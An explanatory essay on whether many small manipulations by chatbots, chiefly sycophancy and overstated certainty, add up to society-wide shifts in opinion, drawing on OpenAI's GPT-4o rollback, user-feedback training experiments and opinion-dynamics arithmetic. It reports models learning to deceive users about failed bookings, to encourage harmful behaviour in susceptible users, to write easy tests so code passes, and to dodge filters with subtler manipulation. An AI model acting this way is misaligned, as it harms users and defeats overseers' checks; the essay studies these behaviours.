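# Whether many small manipulations by AI systems add up to change across a society

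## The question and three ways it can be meant

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft messages and give advice to more than a billion people. The companies that build them train them partly on signs of whether users liked an answer, and users sometimes like an answer because it flatters them or sounds more certain than the evidence allows. The influence on a person in a single conversation may be slight. AI researchers and political scientists disagree about whether such influence could still change the opinions, habits or culture of a whole society.

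The influence can come from how a model is trained. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to training. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which OpenAI had intended.

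Automated tests had looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later, on 28 April. In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

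That tilt was strong enough to show up within days, but a weaker one from the same source might not be. Suppose an assistant, without anyone planning it, agrees with people slightly too readily or states shaky claims slightly too firmly, in millions of separate conversations over years, while no single user has much to complain about.

### The terms

An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which a learning system collects the reward it is trained to increase. For a chatbot, it is usually one conversation. What happens to the user after the episode ends does not affect the reward.

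*Manipulation* here means influence on a person that works by means other than informing them or giving them good reasons, whether or not anyone intended it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions by four ingredients: an incentive to influence people, intent to do so, covertness (the person does not realise what is happening) and harm. A definition that does not require intent suits this question because intent is hard to establish in a machine, and because unintended influence would affect people just as intended influence would. Overstated certainty counts as manipulation when people are persuaded by the confident tone rather than the evidence. Accurate information does not count, even if it moves a hundred million people's opinions in the same direction, so a large change in public opinion after the arrival of chatbots would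 not by itself be a sign of manipulation.

The *per-interaction effect* is the average change in a person's belief, attitude or behaviour that one interaction causes. It is separate from how often a system behaves manipulatively. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries, calls the frequency "propensity" and the effect "efficacy". A society's total exposure depends on both. A trick that works well but appears once in ten thousand conversations may affect the average less than a weak one that appears in half of them.

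Researchers mostly express effects on attitudes as fractions of a *standard deviation* (SD), the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. For example, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a shift of 0.034 SD, which was 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If attitudes follow a bell curve and opinion on an issue splits evenly, moving everyone by 0.01 SD carries about 0.4 per cent of the population across the midpoint.

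Finally, a *macroscopic change* is a lasting change in a society's average, its spread of views or its norms that would not have happened without the AI systems. The last condition is the hardest to establish. Carroll and colleagues point out that individuals change even when no one manipulates them, so a test of influence should compare a person with how they would have changed anyway, rather than with their earlier self. This comparison is even harder for a society, because there is no copy of it without chatbots.

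### Why no long-range goal is needed

AI systems could change a society without the plan, extending over months or years, that doing so deliberately would presumably require. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. If the reward is a user's approval of a reply, and users on average approve slightly more of replies that agree with them, training tends to strengthen agreement. The reward doesn't measure what the user, or the country, will think next month, so any effect on society would be a by-product that training neither rewards nor corrects.

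An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour. A model may have too little training or data to learn it, or a competing reward may suppress it, as OpenAI's main signal apparently did until the GPT-4o update. Short episodes also rule out some kinds of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot addict someone in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could try. Flattery and false confidence, though, are rewarded within a single conversation, and there is some sign of this in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up at above the usual rate. The paper allows that users may really want to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings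 would reflect a preference and not just a weakness in the rating system. A system trained on the ratings would learn the same behaviour either way.

The by-product could affect a whole society because the conversations have a common source. Human advisers have different habits, so their biases partly offset one another. Conversations with one model all share any bias its training left, even if the copies of the model don't coordinate. This is called *correlated influence*.

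A very large number of people now use AI systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. The number of people who could be influenced on a given topic is much smaller, because a user who wants a spreadsheet formula or a recipe offers little opportunity for influence on anything important.

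### Three claims that are often run together

People who say that small manipulations "add up" may mean that the effects sum, that social processes enlarge the sum, or that the result is large enough to matter. Each claim depends on different facts, so evidence for one may not bear on the others.

If "add up" means summing effects across people, small effects on many people still produce only a small change in the average. If a chatbot moves each of a billion people by 0.01 SD in the same direction, the average moves by 0.01 SD, exactly as it would in a town of a thousand. Adding users shifts more of society, but it doesn't shift each person further. If only a third of the population uses the chatbot, the average moves by a third as much.

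Repetition could make the change deeper. A hundred pushes of 0.01 standard deviations on the same person would add up to one standard deviation, a very large change, if each push lasted and the hundredth worked as well as the first. Both conditions are doubtful. An effect's *persistence*, the share of it that remains after a given time, is often well below one, and a person may reach a point where they can't or won't move further.

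The pushes must also point the same way. A hundred million unrelated pushes of 0.01 SD, in both directions, would typically leave the average within about a millionth of an SD of where it started. Of the two faults in the opening example, overstating certainty about a particular claim pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, while flattery pushes a socialist to the left and a conservative to the right. Flattery therefore moves the two apart but may leave average opinion unchanged. Both may also grow more confident. That would be a shift in a common direction, but a survey that measured only opinions and not confidence would miss it.

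Social processes can enlarge the sum of individual effects only if people influenced by a chatbot go on to influence others, including some who never used it (a *spillover*). Their influence must also be stronger than the social pull in the other direction, since friends who have not changed their minds tend to draw a person back towards the group.

Models can also pass behavior on to other models through published text. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the posts and articles entered the training data of later models. Unrelated systems, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could then behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say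 the harm was small, and Sydney was a striking character that people enjoyed sharing. Slightly excessive agreeableness lacks that appeal, so it would have to spread some other way.

A small effect can also grow within one person's life. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and makes the next decision from there. For example, a person who leaves a partner because of a chatbot's verdict cannot simply undo the breakup when the verdict stops seeming persuasive. An effect on behaviour might therefore outlast the effect on belief that caused it. This is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues cannot test it because their data consist of single conversation transcripts.

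Whether the result is large enough to matter depends on what it is supposed to change. The 0.4 per cent of people in the earlier example could decide a close referendum but would be invisible in almost any account of a nation's culture. A great deal of harm can also occur while the average, the spread and the norms of a society stay the same. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they examined. At a hundred million conversations a day, a rate slightly below one in a thousand would mean tens of thousands of such conversations daily, which is serious for the people concerned. Conversely, a shift can be real, universal and harmless, such as a fashion for certain words.

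### Who worries and who doubts

Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest case for concern. They argue that gradual advances in AI could deprive humanity of influence over its own institutions, even without a sudden takeover or AI systems coordinating to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If machines take over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. They describe culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread, some at the expense of the people who adopt them. The damage used to be limited because ideas that ruined communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems that produce, select and transmit culture could loosen that limit and find ways to exploit human weaknesses faster than societies learn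 to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues give small nudges a minor part in their argument. They mention that AI tools subtly steer what people create by suggesting phrasings and shaping aesthetic choices, but their main claim is that machines displace people. That claim would hold even if AI systems were honest in every conversation. It therefore supports the idea that AI could change a society gradually, but it is little help in judging whether small manipulations add up.

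Anthropic, a company that makes these systems, addresses the question much more directly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. The document says that Claude talks with a great many people at once, and warns that if Claude nudges them towards its own views, this "could have an outsized effect on society compared with a single individual". It names excessive dependence on AI and a "homogenization of views" among the results to avoid, and asks Claude by default not to volunteer political opinions. The passage is a precaution and does not estimate the size of the effect. As the arithmetic above suggests, "outsized" certainly describes the number of people reached, but it may or may not describe how far each of them moves.

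Such worries are common among specialists. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a survey in which 79 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. Simon and Altay think the fear is overblown, at least about elections, and three of their replies to it apply more widely.

Simon and Altay begin with the weakness of individual effects. Campaigns spend billions trying to change minds and get little for it. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on candidate choice in American general elections. In response to the objection that repetition might succeed where single messages fail, Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which showing voters an average of 754 political advertisements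 each over eight months had very little effect. They acknowledge that conversations with chatbots persuade people in experiments, but researchers paid the participants to have those conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a clear advantage for AI over skilled human persuaders but leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

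The chatbot competes with other influences on opinion, such as party loyalty (often formed early in life), social position, family, friends and trusted news outlets, and people's attention is limited. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI will dominate public opinion, but a weaker one to the claim that small effects add up. A steady influence still moves average opinion when larger ones are present, as long as they are unrelated to it. The larger influences make the shift harder to see and less important by comparison, but only an opposing influence, such as a rival model with the opposite bias or a friend who argues back, can cancel it.

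People may resist some manipulation themselves. Simon and Altay cite research showing that people give their own beliefs more weight than what others tell them, and are more likely to disbelieve true news than to believe false news. Repeating a claim tends to make it more believable, but not when people distrust the source. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants in which a short warning about AI persuasion gave some protection. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to protect people, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

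The warning draws on the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognise the intent to persuade. This theory fits political advertising better than a helpful assistant, because someone who asks for advice and gets a slightly too agreeable answer has no campaign to be suspicious of. Trust in these systems could also change. In the survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7 per cent used it for that, but Simon and Altay expect trust to grow as the models become more accurate.

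## What systems rewarded for single interactions learn to do

A system that recommends news can raise its score for predicting clicks either by learning more about what readers like or by changing readers so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced a term for the second route. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data a learning system receives that the system's own behaviour causes. For a recommender or a chatbot, that means a change in its users. Some such changes are welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer. They become a problem when designers want the system to predict readers better and it changes the readers instead.

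### Incentives a learner may never find

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* when the behaviour would improve performance. They call the incentive *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. For example, changing a reader's tastes would improve a recommender's later scores, so an incentive to change them is present. The incentive stays hidden if training never links the article shown today to the reader's clicks next month.

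The researchers tested this in environments so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating therefore averages zero points a round, compared with minus half a point for always defecting. But a learner that counts only the current round should defect every time, and under simple training methods the learners almost always did.

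The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each learner still trained on the current round alone. But when the outer loop compared the learners, those that had been cooperating were collecting points from their earlier moves, so it tended to copy them, and in large populations cooperation often became common. Even without an outer loop, three of five learners using an algorithm called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because they credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

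A toy news recommender behaved similarly. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' tastes drifted faster and further. The researchers had built drift into the environment, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real tastes change. But it suggests that selection among short-sighted learners can speed up whatever drift is possible. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own past influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

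Chatbot companies also run a loose outer loop when they train several versions of a model, try some on users and release the one that does best. If they judge versions partly by whether people come back, this selection favours effects that outlast a conversation, even when training rewarded each version one conversation at a time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Picking one version from a handful is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the winners, so its effects are probably weaker too.

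### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for manipulation in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and rewarded it for positive ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the model could gain nothing from a longer plan. After each round, they retrained the model on the conversations with especially high or low ratings.

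The model was trained with users in four settings. As a chatbot therapist, it learned to encourage users who confided a temptation, such as drug use, to give in. When booking software failed without users seeing it, the model learned to tell them that their ticket was booked or to talk them out of the trip. With users who were undecided about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. When users asked political questions, it agreed more and more strongly with whatever view the question implied. The model learned these behaviors in only a few rounds of training.

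In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation, which did not have to state that the person was gullible. It gave these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice, because that earned the most reward.

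Targeting of this kind makes any society-wide effect harder to estimate. If a model moves 2 per cent of its users by half a standard deviation and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by 0.01 SD, the same as if it had moved every user by 0.01 SD. The harm is very different in the two cases, and ordinary tests may miss it. The manipulative models scored about the same as the original on most of the standard sycophancy and toxicity tests that the researchers tried.

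Attempts to fix the training had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the data, only slightly reduced the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved its scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

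Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in these experiments so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they concede that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do when such users exist, but they do not measure how common such users are.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that real users attached to its replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28 per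 cent more hearts, though the absolute rise was tiny, from about 0.10 to 0.128 per cent of messages.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Helpfulness scores fell by 16 per cent in the strongest version and 4 per cent in a milder one. The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often, sometimes mid-conversation, because users tend to leave a heart as they sign off. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Rewarding single messages had thus made the chatbot quicker to end conversations, whereas people usually fear that systems seeking approval will prolong them. Han and colleagues found nothing as harmful as the simulated therapist, but they mainly examined tone, helpfulness and safety scores, and might have missed a behaviour aimed at a few users.

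Most companies combine user ratings with other signals, often including a *preference model*, which scores replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgment, for example by ruling on a moral question, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgment, so on this evidence the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

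The same researchers found that users give lower ratings when they come to regret a conversation before rating it. Conversations in which people adopted false beliefs got above-average approval. But approval was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice, and many of those people came back to say they regretted it. Someone who discovers a problem a month later has usually already given a positive rating.

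### One update for every user

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined training on user ratings with selection among versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

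OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it prominently. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and one default personality, and within two days everyone using that default had the new behavior.

Users noticed the flattery before it showed up in the company's measurements. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got a hopeful assessment of a mock plan for a "soggy cereal cafe". On Sunday night, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It then withdrew the update completely.

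The quick reversal is reassuring about crude flattery, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. The company did not release a noticeably less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. The milder flattery therefore went on for much longer than the few days of flattery that people could laugh at. This is one case, and neither of OpenAI's accounts of it measures whether users' opinions or habits changed.

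Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old manner. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the model's remaining fans protested, though the company said only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it daily, according to Fortune (2026).

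### Short-sighted training and late corrections

One way to address effects across conversations is to make the learner even more short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without making the system useless at long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow, so it can reinforce an early action for setting up a later one. MONA counts only the immediate reward plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without waiting to see the outcome.

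In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. Under MONA, writing easy tests earned the model no later reward, and its programs did much better on a separate set of demanding tests.

MONA does not help with flattery, which earns its reward at once, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem it cannot solve. The method also leaves the system an incentive to sway the overseer whose approval counts toward its reward. But it could stop a chatbot from learning to work over many steps to make a user dependent on it for the sake of later rewards.

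Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks short-sighted manipulation could lead to something worse. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI's advantage over people would lie mainly in short, well-defined tasks, which made long-term scheming by AI less of a danger. Christiano agreed that AI's advantage would lie there but disagreed that this reduced the danger. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for how the software performs in its first hour of use. The reward favours good code, but also code that hides faults, fakes user reports or manipulates the users who write them. Christiano expected small cases of this but did not think they mattered much in themselves.

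Christiano was concerned about how the system would respond to correction. If the company discovers some of the tampering weeks later, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back, it may train the system on those incidents as examples of what not to do. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually discover, which requires it to consider events long after its task is over. In the second case, the company would have selected for a long-sighted system despite starting with a short-sighted one. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance of a significant tampering problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

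Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops a similar argument for newer systems. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode will probably reveal this eventually, because it has little reason to hide what it does once the reward is secure. If developers train against every sign of this, they may be left with systems that forgo reward now in order to keep their influence later. The booking experiment supports part of the argument, since filtering out the lies left a subtler behaviour in their place. But the model's time horizon did not lengthen, so the experiment cannot support the claim that such training leads to systems that seek later influence.

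A participant in the exchange with Christiano objected that tampering mainly harms whoever uses the AI, whereas nearly all the damage from carbon emissions falls on other people. The participant compared a manipulative system to a dishonest employee or careless bookkeeping, both of which firms take some trouble to avoid. On this view, disaster could follow only if the tampering stayed so well hidden that company leaders never saw it hurting their business. Christiano accepted that tampering would probably hurt the business somewhat, but doubted that this would lead to a real solution. A company can quickly make a visible problem disappear with a little more training, and he fears that companies will do this instead.

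The objection seems stronger for software than for flattery. A company loses money when it runs broken code, but it may gain loyal customers when its chatbot flatters people, while the harm falls on the users and those around them. Companies do face consequences for severe harm, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. But a company is unlikely to be sued because its chatbot was slightly too agreeable in an ordinary conversation.

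### Which way the push goes

Political flattery is *user-specific*. It pushes people towards the views they already hold, so much of its effect on average opinion cancels out. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on political questions agreed with each user instead of promoting one position. If most users lean one way, though, such influence moves the average further that way.

Some evidence suggests that flattery also pushes people in the same direction, towards greater confidence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarizes a study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people more extreme and more certain.

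Personal disputes show a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed their own real conflicts with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who dealt with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If both parties to a quarrel consulted the same chatbot, both could come away more stubborn. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to a possible shift in reliance from people to AI, because other people come to seem like harder work. This effect also does not depend on what the user believes.

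Who gives the ratings also affects the direction. A model trained on users' ratings can use their conversations to adapt to each user. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so Williams and colleagues reason that it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, which it would then use on everyone. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. Sounding too certain in an answer is an example of a trick that works on raters in general.

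Naveed and Fain tested how much approval an assistant loses by being less agreeable. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the default 60 per cent and the most sycophantic 9 per cent. Yet the participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default.

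The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose some confidence in their views than people who talked to the default. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed small differences in opinion. The sycophantic versions earned no detectably better ratings than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one standard test. Ratings like these would give a company a reason to avoid the blunt assistant, but little reason to make the default more flattering.

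## When small shifts add up, fade or spread

A mild tilt that users don't mind could stay in a default model for years. Its effect on a society would depend mainly on how quickly each push wears off and how people influence one another afterwards. Arithmetic can show how much the outcome depends on each of these factors, but their values have to come from elsewhere.

### Averages over many people

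Suppose a chatbot shifts every user's attitude on some issue by the same small amount, d, and each user's attitude also changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation s. The average attitude of N users then moves by d, give or take s divided by the square root of N. If s is half the standard deviation (SD) of attitudes across people, the random part of the average is typically 0.05 SD in a group of a hundred, enough to hide a common shift of 0.03 SD. Among a hundred million people, the random part is 0.00005 SD, and the common shift is 600 times larger.

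The random parts cancel like this only if they are independent, and people who ask the same model about the same topic may all encounter the same quirk. Suppose the correlation between any two users' random changes is just 0.01, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In a very large population, the random part of the average then levels off at s times the square root of 0.01, which is 0.05 SD, a thousand times the figure for independent changes. A model with no overall slant could therefore still move average opinion on particular issues, in directions nobody could predict beforehand.

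A shift of 0.03 SD is close to the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues measured in their eight-week experiment. If everyone shifts that much in the same direction, and attitudes follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of an issue, about 1.2 per cent of people cross the midpoint (0.03 times the curve's height there, about 0.4). An even split becomes 51.2 to 48.8. Fewer people cross when opinion is already lopsided. If the average sits one SD from the midpoint, so that 84 per cent of people are on one side, about 0.7 per cent cross.

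### Pushes that fade

Repeated contact can build a larger shift in each person, but some of that shift fades between contacts. If each contact adds an amount e, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades before the next one, the total grows toward e/f, the level at which the loss between contacts equals the gain from each.

With e at 0.01 SD and f at 0.2, the total settles at 0.05 SD. With f at 0.02, it settles at 0.5 SD, ten times as much from pushes of the same strength. It also takes longer to settle, reaching nine tenths of its limit after about 114 contacts rather than about ten. Researchers who followed people through only ten contacts would find shifts of about 0.045 and 0.09 SD, and would badly underestimate how far apart the two cases end up.

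The fraction of a shift that fades between contacts depends on how often people use the chatbot. Suppose half of any shift fades in a month. Someone who gets a push of 0.01 SD every day loses about 2.3 per cent of the accumulated shift between contacts, and the shift settles at 0.44 SD. Someone who gets the same push once a week loses about 15 per cent, and the shift settles at 0.07 SD. Average effects could therefore hide a large difference between heavy and occasional users.

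In both cases the shift fades once the contacts stop, so a lasting change needs either continued exposure or some part of each push that never fades. If only 5 per cent of every 0.01 SD push were permanent, a thousand contacts would produce a lasting shift of 0.5 SD. Experiments can measure persistence over weeks or months, but it is harder to tell a very slow decline from a permanent effect.

All of this assumes that the hundredth push works as well as the first. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, which discusses how psychologists should interpret small effects, lists repetition as a process that enlarges them. Habituation (a weakening response to something familiar), counteracting responses and homeostasis (the tendency to return to a usual level) work in the opposite direction. Habituation alone can keep the total small. If each push is 5 per cent weaker than the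 one before, an endless series that starts at 0.01 SD adds up to only 0.2 SD, even if people forget nothing.

*Habituation effect in social networks* names habituation as a main reason why web users stop noticing banner advertisements and click on them less. But it reports that interest in a familiar product can revive after a break. A chatbot's slant may be harder to get used to than a banner, since the wording changes with every conversation and many users never notice the slant.

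Psychologists have already argued over whether small effects add up. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* objects to the claim that small effects become consequential as they accumulate. One of its examples is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link groups with good or bad words. The test's defenders had said that its small effects build up over time, but according to the paper they had neither shown this empirically nor specified how it would happen. Claims about chatbots need the same evidence and explanation. Without a measured value of f, an effect of 0.01 SD per conversation could add up to a negligible total or a very large one.

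### Pulls, flattery and rivals

The direction of the pushes determines how both the average and the spread of a society's views change. Suppose a model moves everyone 5 per cent of the way towards a fixed point one standard deviation (SD) above the average. The average rises by 0.05 SD and the spread shrinks by 5 per cent. People whose views were already beyond that point move back towards it.

Flattery does the reverse. If it pushes each person 5 per cent further from the average, the average stays the same and the spread grows by 5 per cent. On a bell curve, a small increase in spread causes a proportionally larger increase in the number of people at the extremes. The share more than two of the original standard deviations from the average rises from 4.6 to 5.7 per cent, an increase of about a quarter.

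Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result for users who reason perfectly from the evidence they get. Each user tells a chatbot one hypothesis, chosen with a probability that matches their belief in it. The chatbot replies with examples that fit that hypothesis, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. If a hundred users all think explanation A is 70 per cent likely and explanation B 30 per cent, about seventy will name A and grow surer of it, while about thirty will name B and grow surer of that. On average these shifts cancel exactly, so the group's average belief in A stays at 70 per cent even as individuals move towards certainty in opposite explanations.

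In this model, an honest source would have moved the whole group towards the truth, so an unchanged average is an effect of the flattery. Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which was that all three were even. After three rounds, 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples had found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic did.

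In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who began with no view either way on a question and talked to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99 per cent certain of the false answer. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users reached that level of certainty in the false answer than with an impartial chatbot. The simulated users had nobody else to talk to and no other source of facts, so the model describes a spiral within a conversation better than it describes change across a society.

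Rival models can offset each other's effect on average opinion. If 60 per cent of people use a model that pushes them 0.03 SD one way and 40 per cent use one that pushes equally hard the other way, the average moves by only 0.006 SD, but the two groups move 0.06 SD apart. Competition between chatbots with opposite biases would therefore limit the shift in average opinion while adding some division.

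### How people pass opinions on

So far each person has responded only to a chatbot. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) sets out a model of how people respond to one another, which later researchers have extended to media and AI. In its most common form, each person starts with an opinion between 0 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favour). At every step, they form a new opinion by mixing their original one with the average of the current opinions of the people around them. The weight on their original opinion is their *stubbornness*, L, and the weight on the average is 1 − L.

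If two friends start at 0.2 and 0.8, listen only to each other and have a stubbornness of 0.5, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. They move closer but never agree, because neither gives up the original view completely. Their average is still 0.5. Earlier models gave original opinions no lasting weight and mostly predicted consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen wanted a single process that could explain both conformity and persistent disagreement.

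Experiments support parts of this picture. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, Chacoma and Zanette (2015) complained that most mathematical models of opinion had so little empirical grounding that they were "mere metaphors" for real behaviour. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) had 861 people judge the colours in an image or count the objects in it, then revise their answers twice after seeing other people's. A simple averaging model with the same weights for everyone predicted final answers better than assuming that nobody would change, with 31 per cent less error in one task and 18 per cent less in the other. When revising, most people gave the group's average less than half the weight.

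That last finding matters because social processes enlarge a bias only when people give a good deal of weight to other people's views. But it comes from strangers sharing guesses about pictures. People may be more stubborn about abortion than about the number of objects in an image, or may listen more closely to friends than to strangers online.

### An AI that edits the conversation

A chatbot can influence someone's political views indirectly, by rewriting what other people say to them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models change the opinions in posts they help people write. They tested nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models either turned a person's argument into a post or improved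 an existing post, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

An automatic classifier scored the opinion in each text from 0 to 1 before and after the edit. The main analysis left out posts that switched sides, because a user would obviously reject those edits. All nine models still introduced directional biases, though not on every topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, pushed posts significantly in favour of five of the six topics in the improvement test and against the sixth, atheism. In one typical case, a different model rewrote a feminist's wry remark about being thought ugly as a proud statement of support for equality, which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

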